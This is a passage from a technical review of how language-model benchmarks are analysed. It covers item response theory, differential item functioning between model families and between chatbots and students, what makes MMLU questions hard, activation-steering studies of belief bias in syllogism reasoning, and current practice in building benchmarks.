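The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore θ − b. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance at a difficulty of 1, and a 27% chance at 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of answers. The equation resembles the mixed-effects model for content categories, but here we are mainly interested in the estimates for individual items.

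Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object to using an item's failure rate as its difficulty, because the rate ignores how capable the failing models are. An item that only weak models attempted will look harder than it is. But if every model answers every item, the simplest version of IRT ranks the items and models exactly as their failure rates and percentage scores do, because its estimates depend only on the number of correct answers for each item and each model.

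More complex versions can change the order. The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Correct answers on highly discriminating items count for more. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. A three-parameter version also allows for lucky guesses.

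Evaluators often use IRT to shorten tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, and predicts the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. To find content effects, researchers instead need to know which items don't fit the common pattern.

### When an item favors one family

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another even though both have equal ability. For language models, the groups can be model families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

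Suppose that two families have 400 models each, and that a reasoning benchmark includes a question about solvents. An evaluator sorts the models by their scores on the rest of the benchmark. Each family has 200 weaker models and 200 stronger ones, with matching scores across the two families. The numbers of models that answer the solvent question correctly are as follows (all figures are invented).

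| Score on the other questions | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Stronger models | 180 of 200 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Family A does better at both levels. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 in family A and 0.67 in family B among the weaker models, and 9 and 4 among the stronger models. The odds ratio is 2.25 at both levels, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds.

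The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard technique in school testing, combines the levels into one odds ratio, α. Testing organizations often convert it to −2.35 × ln(α), which is −1.9 here. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes a scale on which an absolute value below 1 is negligible and one of at least 1.5 is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. With 800 models, the solvent question meets both conditions for a large difference.

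Two model families can have different raw scores on a question without differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 40% of weaker models and 80% of stronger models answer a question correctly, whichever family they belong to. If three-quarters of family A's models are strong but only a quarter of family B's are, A will score 70% and B 50%, even though equally able models from the two families do equally well.

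DIF analysis can also miss a content effect completely. If solvents make a question harder for all models by the same amount, the extra difficulty raises b and neither family has an advantage. If every question in the benchmark is about solvents, one family's weakness with solvents lowers its ability estimates instead of appearing as DIF. DIF analysis can reveal a content effect only if the effect differs between groups and the benchmark also has items without it.

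### Close rankings on low-DIF items

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined whether test questions that favor some model families affect rankings. They used models' existing answers to MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They assigned models to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi family based on the models' names. They ranked between 204 and 673 models on each benchmark.

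The researchers divided the people and organizations that had uploaded the models into two halves. In one half, they estimated each model's ability along 8 to 128 dimensions, without using the family names. Using many dimensions allows for a model being good at mathematics but bad at history. They then estimated how much each item still favored or penalized each family. An item's residual DIF is the effect for the family it favors most minus the effect for the family it favors least.

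Next, they grouped the items by subject or task and by easiness, and kept the half with the lowest residual DIF in each group. They weighted these items so that each group counted as much as in the full benchmark, and used them to score the other half of the models. Then they swapped the two halves of the models and repeated the procedure.

Halving the number of items in any test will reverse some close rankings by chance, so Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets for comparison, with the same number of items from each group. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other.

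| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

In the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed the order of as many model pairs as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items.

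Overall rankings changed little. Their correlation with the original rankings (Kendall's τ) was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5–4.2% of all cross-family pairs changed order. No family gained consistently. On average, the same Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU when only low-DIF items counted, but lost 0.5 points on HellaSwag.

The weights kept the mix of subjects the same, so a different mix doesn't explain the reversals. Zheng and Yang also matched the random subsets to the low-DIF items on discrimination, which is how well items separate models. In the first four benchmarks, the share of close pairs reversed was still 14 to 24 percentage points higher with the low-DIF items than with the random subsets, so weaker discrimination doesn't explain the reversals either.

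It is less certain that family differences cause most of the effect, because close pairs from the same family also changed order more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, by about 10 points in each of the four benchmarks. So the low-DIF items must differ from the others in some way that also matters within a family. The increase was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families.

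With a second method of estimating ability, the difference from random subsets fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. Both of the lower figures are below the 10 points that the first method found for pairs from the same family. Zheng and Yang didn't repeat the same-family comparison with the second method, so the part due to family could be small on those two benchmarks.

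Zheng and Yang stress that the low-DIF ranking isn't necessarily more correct than the original. Removing questions that favor a model family could hide a real strength. But someone choosing between two models whose scores differ by half a point has good reason to ignore the difference.

### Do the favored items have something in common?

If subject matter caused the residual DIF, items with high and low DIF should differ in what they are about. Zheng and Yang looked for such differences in a content audit. From each benchmark, they took 50 items that were in the top fifth for DIF in both halves of the data. They paired each with an item of the same subject or task and similar difficulty that was outside the top fifth in both halves, which gave 250 pairs.

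GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 separately labeled all 500 items without knowing which ones had high DIF. They answered yes or no on ten characteristics:

- quantitative or symbolic reasoning
- reasoning with formal rules
- factual knowledge of a field
- reading in context
- common sense or narrative reasoning
- space or time
- wordplay
- negation or exceptions
- code or structured data
- telling similar wrong answers apart

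Zheng and Yang decided in advance to count a link as confirmed only if both labelers found a significant difference of at least eight percentage points in the same direction, and that direction appeared in at least three benchmarks. None of the ten characteristics met these conditions. The largest difference was in space or time, which the first labeler found 9.6 points less often in high-DIF items. The second labeler found a difference of only 0.8 points, and neither result was significant after correction for testing ten characteristics.

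The reversals show that the choice of items matters, but the audit found no broad kind of content that explains which items matter. It would therefore be wrong to cite the reversals as evidence of a content effect without also reporting the audit.

The audit could still have missed an effect of subject matter. Most of the labels describe kinds of reasoning rather than subject matter, and "factual knowledge of a field" applies to both chemistry and law. Each pair also came from a single subject, so the comparison couldn't show whether chemistry questions tend to favor one family of models. The many dimensions of ability had probably already absorbed some of the families' strengths in whole subjects before the comparison was made.

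The sample was also fairly small. If the two items in a pair received different labels 30% of the time, a true difference would have to be about 10 points for a test using one labeler's labels to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without correcting for running ten tests. No human expert checked the labels. The two labelers usually agreed, but they were models from the same company and could easily make the same mistakes.

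Another analysis did find a pattern at the level of subjects and tasks. Using half of the data from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, Zheng and Yang picked the two groups of items that favored each model family most and the two that favored it least. In 58 of the 60 cases, the effect had the same direction in the other half. Families therefore seem to have consistent strengths and weaknesses in particular groups of items. But the groups in BIG-Bench Hard are different tasks, and those in MMLU are subjects that the test is meant to cover, so neither pattern is necessarily construct-irrelevant variance.

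### DIF from topics that belong in the test

Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American students in grades 3 to 11. They trained language models to predict from an item's text how much it would favor one group of students over another, which is known as differential item functioning (DIF). They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to find words associated with DIF.

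Many of these words marked minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. As a hypothetical example, the word "triangle" might predict DIF because one group is relatively better at geometry. Removing every question with the word would make the groups' results more alike, but it would also remove geometry from the mathematics test.

Maeda and Lu suggest that this is why experts who review high-DIF items often get confusing or inconclusive results. They look for unfair content but find ordinary questions about part of the syllabus. The null result in Zheng and Yang's audit could have a similar explanation, though their data can't confirm it.

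Across eight pairs of student groups, the text explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF. The models' input excluded the reading and listening passages, an omission that affected 37% of the items, and the DIF estimates contain random error. The item writers had also followed guidelines to avoid irrelevant barriers, so obviously unfair content was probably rare. Items written with less care might contain more of it.

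The same statistical link between DIF and chemistry words could therefore be a defect in a counting test but not in a benchmark of general knowledge.

### Items that separate people from chatbots

DIF analysis can also compare people with language models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used a 22-question high school chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

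The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 questions. A second method, logistic regression, flagged 20. It predicts each answer from the test-taker's score on the other questions, whether the test-taker is a chatbot, and the interaction between the two. The interaction can reveal a question that favors chatbots only among weak test-takers or only among strong ones.

The researchers report considerable disagreement between the methods, but much of it is probably due to reversed labels in the Mantel–Haenszel table. All 20 questions that the regression flagged also appear in that table, but each is listed there as favoring the opposite group. On chemistry question 16, for example, 92% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 43% of the students'. The two groups had similar averages on the whole test, yet the table lists the question as favoring students.

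To see how often the methods raise false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The regression never flagged an entrance exam question, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the repetitions. These three had almost no correlation with students' scores on the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend using the regression only on questions with a correlation of at least 0.2. The Mantel–Haenszel method raised occasional false alarms on many more questions.

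Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions. Chatbots had an advantage on questions with clear rules, such as conservation of mass, and avoided some common student misconceptions. Students had an advantage on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. In one subtly worded question, gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions", from which a chemist can infer that the volumes are proportional to the number of molecules.

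All of these are chemistry questions, so the experts' explanations concern format, wording and number of steps rather than subject matter. The experts also knew which group each question favored and didn't examine unflagged questions, where diagrams may be just as common. And 20 attempts by each of six chatbots are much weaker evidence about chatbots in general than one attempt by each of 120 would be.

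Testing companies usually estimate an item's difficulty from people's answers. Sühr and colleagues object to applying these estimates to language models without checking that they still hold. They can fail when there is differential item functioning (DIF) between students and chatbots. For example, a question that is hard for students may be easy for a chatbot with the same total score.

### What makes an MMLU question hard?

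Researchers can also estimate the difficulty of each question and try to predict it from the text, instead of comparing groups. Paquin and Jain (2026) did this in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* for all 14,042 questions in MMLU, using answers from 1,000 open-weight models. They measured nine features of each question, including the length of its chain of reasoning, the complexity of its grammar, its share of named people and places, and the rarity of its words.

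| Information used for the prediction | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| The nine features | 3.3% |
| Features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| A small language model's reading of the question and options | 12.7% |
| The name of the subject alone | 13.5% |
| The small model's reading plus the subject | 16.0% |

A question's subject alone predicts its observed difficulty about four times as well as all nine features together. This association is clear, but it isn't evidence of a content effect, because questions in one MMLU subject also share a source, a format and a style.

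Random error can't account for the unexplained part, since difficulty estimates from two separate groups of 500 models had a correlation of 0.99. Paquin and Jain tried only one small model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. A larger model that knows more of the answers might predict difficulty much better.

They also claim that MMLU's total score mainly measures recall of facts and not reasoning. They treat its science and mathematics subjects as demanding more reasoning, and the other subjects, which contain 78% of the questions, as demanding more recall. But the estimated correlation between models' abilities in the two groups is 0.965, so a model that is good at one group is nearly always good at the other.

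The paper reports that 11 of the 50 best models on the whole test (22%) are not among the 50 best in science and mathematics. When random sets of subjects were used instead of science and mathematics, an average of 22.4% of the top 50 were displaced. The 22% displacement is therefore little evidence of an effect specific to reasoning, but it does show that a total score can be a poor guide to performance on a subset of subjects.

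Paquin and Jain found a floor effect that could also mislead other studies. At first, stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy than weaker ones as questions required longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77. But simulated data without this difference gave −0.90. Weak models were already near the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall, as in the counting tests. After they added guessing to the statistical model, only a small difference remained.

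### Rating what each item demands

IRT difficulty depends on which models took the test. When Paquin and Jain estimated it once from 99 older models and once from 606 recent ones, the correlation between the two sets of estimates fell to 0.83. Difficulty also depends on the language of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated the difficulty of the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the range.

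*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) offers an alternative that doesn't depend on the test-takers. It provides 18 rubrics for rating how much of a particular ability or kind of knowledge an item requires. The ratings are meant to explain what a benchmark measures, produce an ability profile for each model, and predict that model's performance on new tasks.

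*Scales++* (2025) reused the method, with GPT-4o rating each item from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and attention and scanning. Five separate scales cover knowledge of natural science, social science, applied science, formal science and everyday customs.

Rating each demand on a separate scale could help distinguish legitimate knowledge demands from content effects. Suppose two reasoning questions have the same ratings on every scale, but one is about enzymes and the other is about trains. If models do much worse on the enzyme questions across many such pairs, the rated demands don't explain the gap. A gap between questions with different natural science ratings would be less surprising, and might be acceptable if the benchmark is supposed to include science.

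This use depends on ratings that are free of content effects. GPT-4o might rate counting a list of solvents as requiring more science than counting a list of cities because solvents look more technical, although neither task requires any science. The analysis would then wrongly attribute a lower score on solvents to the knowledge required. An evaluator could check for this by having the same model rate pairs of items that differ only in content.

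### Too few models, or too many relatives

Benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, whereas school tests typically have a few dozen questions and thousands of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of fitting IRT on answers simulated under 18,000 conditions modeled on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

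Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about using few models. They estimated item difficulty in 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for most of them, and concluded that 12 were enough because the estimates stayed stable when they left out any one model. They had chosen the models to cover a wide range of ability, and each model answered each question up to 32 times.

Both findings can be right, because the number of models needed depends on the purpose. Twelve varied models may be enough to separate easy questions from hard ones. But splitting them into four families would leave three models in each, far too few to show that a question favors one family.

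A large number of models can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit included only 869 distinct ones, built from about 50 combinations of family and size. Many were versions of the same base model with different further training, so they probably share much of their knowledge and many errors. If a base model never learned one fact about solvents, dozens of models built from it may miss the same question, and a standard significance test would count each miss as separate evidence.

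This may be one reason why DIF is so common in language models. Paquin and Jain compared other model families with Llama and found moderate or large DIF in 30% of MMLU questions for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. In Maeda and Lu's school data, only about 6% of items had moderate or large DIF between boys and girls. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the school items, unlike MMLU's questions, were written to avoid DIF.

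Shared ancestry also affects Zheng and Yang's study. They kept each uploader's models in one half of the data, but two uploaders can publish versions of the same base model, so related models can end up in both halves. Agreement between the halves is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. The reversals persisted after Zheng and Yang removed models whose names suggested merging or distillation, but such a filter doesn't remove all related models.

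### From a flagged item to an experiment

None of these analyses can establish that subject matter caused a difference in scores. Suppose that 40 questions about solvents in a reasoning benchmark favor family A over equally able models from family B. Family A may be better at chemistry, or its training data may have included those questions. The questions may also contain more negations than the others, which family A may handle better. Any of these causes could produce the same table of right and wrong answers.

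The table also contains no information about content that the benchmark lacks. If no question involves phone numbers, even a perfect analysis of a million answers can't show how phone numbers would affect the scores.

Existing results are still an easy way to choose what to test. An experimenter could reword the 40 solvent questions and, separately, replace the solvents with cities. If family A's advantage remains after the rewording but disappears after the replacement, subject matter is the likely cause.

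The experimenter should also give the original questions to models that played no part in selecting them. The most extreme DIF estimates are partly due to chance, so the selected items will usually show less DIF in new data. In Zheng and Yang's study, only 32–39% of the items in the top fifth for one half of the data were also in the top fifth for the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Without the new models' results on the original questions, the experimenter could mistake this shrinkage for an effect of replacing solvents with cities.

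## Evidence from inside the models

Right and wrong answers don't show how a model arrived at them. Suppose two models both label as valid the invalid argument that roses are flowers because flowers and roses both need water. One may have computed that the argument is invalid, only for a bias toward true statements to override that result just before it answered. The other may have a single internal signal for both "valid" and "true", and so never compute validity separately. Their scores would be the same, so to tell the models apart, researchers have to examine the numbers each one computes before it answers, and change them to see how the answer is affected.

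### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, but patterns across the list often do.

To simplify, suppose each list has only two numbers. Just before the model answers, the lists average (3, 1) for arguments that it calls valid and (1, 2) for arguments that it calls invalid. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1), the direction from "invalid" to "valid". Steering means adding such a direction to the activations while the model processes a new argument. If the answer changes from "invalid" to "valid", the direction has a causal effect on the answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact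 from the activations. It provides weaker evidence than steering because its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers compare two directions, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the direction from "false" to "true" were (2, 1) and the direction from "invalid" to "valid" were (2, −1), their similarity would be (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Adding the truth direction would then also push the model some way toward "valid".

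### The directions for "valid" and "true"

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, compared these two directions in ten open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid. The syllogisms were built from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements were true. The content effect, measured in much the same way as belief bias, ranged from 6 to 42 points when the models answered immediately and from −1 to 15 when they reasoned in writing first.

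The researchers calculated each direction from the activations at the last token before the answer, and grouped the examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Steering with a direction reversed nearly all the answers in the task it came from when applied in late layers, but almost none when applied in early layers.

In the two models that the paper describes in most detail, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. The researchers also calculated directions for two other judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap doesn't occur for every two-way judgment. However, "valid" and "true" both confirm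 a claim, unlike the answers in the other two tasks, so part of the overlap may be a general signal for agreement. A control task with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a word appears in a list, would test this.

Steering with the plausibility direction also changed judgments of validity, and steering with the validity direction changed judgments of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this steering reversed more than three-quarters of the answers at some layers; in the smallest Qwen model, it reversed about half. This is the study's best evidence that the two judgments share part of their computation, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary believable conclusion moves the activations in the plausibility direction.

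Models with more similar directions for validity and plausibility tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and prompting style, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a content effect 5.6 points larger (95% interval 1.0 to 10.1). But a content effect can make the directions look more similar. By my count of Bertolazzi and colleagues' test results, 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The averages for these two groups would therefore differ in plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately.

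This can't explain the whole overlap, because the directions were about as similar when the models reasoned in writing and had much smaller content effects. It could still explain the link between similarity and the size of the content effect. Researchers could check this by putting equal numbers of believable conclusions in each group before averaging.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two judgments. They subtracted the average activations in the truth task from those in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% on questions where logic and belief conflict, and fell from 99% to about 86% on questions where they agree.

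For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70% and the content effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3. The main results table gives the same 96.70% for this model with written reasoning and no steering, so one figure may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer by how well it worked, which probably makes the intervention look better than it is. They report no tests of other abilities.

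### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced the computation in more detail in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, as it completed arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce the right answer, and concentrated on attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some early heads push the model toward the wrong answer, B, by repeating the first premise. A later head suppresses B, and others carry C to the end of the text.

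A circuit is necessary if switching it off lowers performance, and sufficient if the model keeps its original performance with everything else switched off. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient with letters, but with words it was necessary and sufficient only when the premises were true. When they were false, as in "all people are blond", it was still necessary but no longer sufficient.

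Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads carry world knowledge that contaminates the logic. But switching those heads off did not improve performance on false premises, as it should have if they only interfered. The result shows that the model handles such arguments partly outside the circuit, but doesn't establish that the outside part is harmful. Another test gives more direct evidence of a content effect. Changing the subject of the argument, which is irrelevant to the choice between B and C, weakened the preference for the right answer by an average of 0.66 when the arguments used words and 0.00 when they used letters. The effect with words varied widely (standard deviation 1.27).

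### Steering toward correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used steering to reduce content effects in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*). They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and used 2,400 to calculate steering directions and another 2,400 for testing. Each direction was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. The table shows the results for prompts without example questions, at the steering strength that worked best for each model.

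| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
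| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The content effect in this table is hard to interpret because it averages the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gap between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable. A model that called every argument valid would have gaps of 0 and 100, and so a content effect of 50, even though it ignored the content. If the gaps are absolute values, a model that judged arguments only by believability would also score 50. Much of the improvement in Llama 3.2 1B may therefore come from correcting a bias toward one answer. Consistent with this, steering in one direction generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the other raised it on invalid ones.

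Valentino and colleagues chose the steering strength with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. This ratio exaggerates small differences when the content effect is near zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio rose by 468%, although accuracy rose by only one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly criticizes the ranking formula in the SemEval competition on syllogisms, which could excessively penalize accurate systems with little bias when the sample was small.

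Two models didn't improve at any fixed steering strength. For these, the researchers compared the activations for each new argument with stored activations from labeled examples, then steered toward "valid" or "invalid" depending on the closest matches. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% in Llama 3.2 3B but didn't change in Qwen 2.5 3B. This method adds a second classifier that largely decides the answer. The improvement in Llama suggests that its activations contained more accurate information about validity than its answers did, which would be the case if something overrode a correct result. But the classifier may also have learned to recognize argument forms that appeared in both training and testing.

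The researchers checked three of the models for side effects. Steering made them 2–9% worse at predicting ordinary English text, as measured by perplexity. Steering that helps with syllogisms can also harm other kinds of reasoning. Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2% on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, and lost 6.4 points on a test of when formal logic conflicts with common knowledge. The other two models improved on ProntoQA, Llama 3.2 1B by 4.0 points and Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.8.

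### Abstract activation spaces

Maraia and colleagues tried to make a model process an argument about flowers as if its terms were only letters. They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with abstract versions, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". The model's activations for the abstract versions make up what they call an abstract reasoning space. They then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict these activations from the activations for the original wording. The model processes each argument twice, first to calculate the prediction and then with the prediction blended into several middle layers.

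With the Abstractors, six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters improved their average English score from 58 to 97 on a scale that combines accuracy and belief bias. Although the Abstractors were trained only on English, the average also rose from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in English, measured separately from belief bias, rose from roughly 80% to 96%. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked about as well in English.

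These gains are too large to come only from removing content. All six models did better on steered English arguments than on abstract ones. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 84% of the abstract arguments right and about 98% of the English ones after steering. This is probably because training pulled each argument toward abstract examples with the same correct answer and away from examples with the opposite answer. The Abstractors could therefore learn to tell valid from invalid arguments themselves, at least for the 24 logical forms in the data.

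At the chosen steering strengths, perplexity rose by no more than about 5%. On a multilingual version of MMLU, steering lowered accuracy more in factual subjects than in reasoning subjects, as expected, since the method suppresses content. A user could use steering only for logic problems.

### Counting and word problems

None of these experiments explains why a model might count cities better than chemicals. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) looked inside seven open-weight models as they counted lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model miscounted common nouns, a probe could recover the true number 85–96% of the time. This suggests the models often had the right count but lost it while producing the answer. However, most common nouns are probably single tokens, so the probe may have read the length of the text rather than a count.

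All seven models were also more accurate on random strings than on common nouns, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens. The main probe experiments used only the nouns, so they can't explain this difference. An explanation that holds for one model also may not hold for another. Qwen and Gemma models both tended to replace odd counts with nearby even numbers, but an intervention that corrected 20–25% of these errors in two Qwen models corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B.

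Some evidence suggests that models set the subject matter aside when solving math problems. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, trained probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Just before the answer, a probe could detect the people and objects in a word problem with 78% accuracy in early layers, but its accuracy was at chance from layer 22. The plan of operations formed by layer 36, and the numbers arrived at layer 40. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) describes a similar but simpler sequence, in which models first work out the abstract problem and then calculate.

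If the model discards the pencils and melons before it plans the calculation, replacing one with the other should have little effect. However, this analysis covered only problems the model had solved and activations just before the answer. The subject could still have influenced the plan through earlier tokens. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that changing names or number formats, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", altered 45% of Mistral-7B's answers to mathematics problems. Copying activations between versions of a question corrected only 3 of the 60 failures tested, so the cause didn't seem to be in any one place in the model.

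### Using this evidence in an evaluation

Steering changes a model's activations without changing the question, so differences in wording or token count can't explain its effects. For syllogisms, steering therefore adds causal evidence that behavioral experiments can't provide. Evaluators building logic tests have good reason to expect content effects in similar models and to include items on which logic and belief conflict.

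The internal evidence is much less useful for predicting the size of the effect. In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, written reasoning cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 points to 9.6, but it did not significantly change the similarity of the two directions across the ten models. An evaluator who measured only that similarity would have expected about the same content effect with and without written reasoning.

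The steering studies also covered only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't steer a closed model, because they have no access to its activations. Its developer could, but would have to repeat the work after further training. That training may also change which content is difficult for the model, as it did in the counting experiments. Comparing scores on matched items requires only the model's answers, so outside evaluators can do it with closed models too.

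## How benchmarks are built now, and proposals for reporting results by content

Outside evaluators can compare a model's scores on matched items only if someone has written them. Benchmark developers rarely choose items with this comparison in mind, and many use whatever questions are easy to obtain.

### Current practice

Bean and colleagues began their review of benchmarks with about 46,000 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini left 522 papers. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a benchmark and answered 21 questions about each. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review doesn't cover the newest benchmarks.

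| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used convenience sampling for some items | 27.0% |
| Used convenience sampling for all items | 12.3% |

About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking items from a source that is already available. Their mix of subjects therefore depends on what the source happened to contain. Most of the benchmarks also lacked a margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a gap in scores between two subjects is real or due to chance.

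The 53.4% includes every paper that offered any evidence of validity, however weak. All the percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues is to report scores by content category, but several are steps toward it. According to the paper, developers should measure the parts of a construct separately, sample items that represent the whole range of the task, and include variations that are known to be difficult for language models. They should also check whether errors correlate with something the benchmark isn't supposed to measure. For example, errors in a counting test might cluster on lists of chemicals.

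One of their examples shows how a convenient source can restrict a test. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made only of AIME questions can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

A broad label can also hide gaps in coverage. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool returns similar items. The researchers searched for 20 broad skills, with six variants of each, and had a language model judge whether the results were relevant. In searches for tasks that involve writing a function, 87% of the results were relevant for Python, compared with 48% for Rust, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. For story writing, the share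 of relevant results ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

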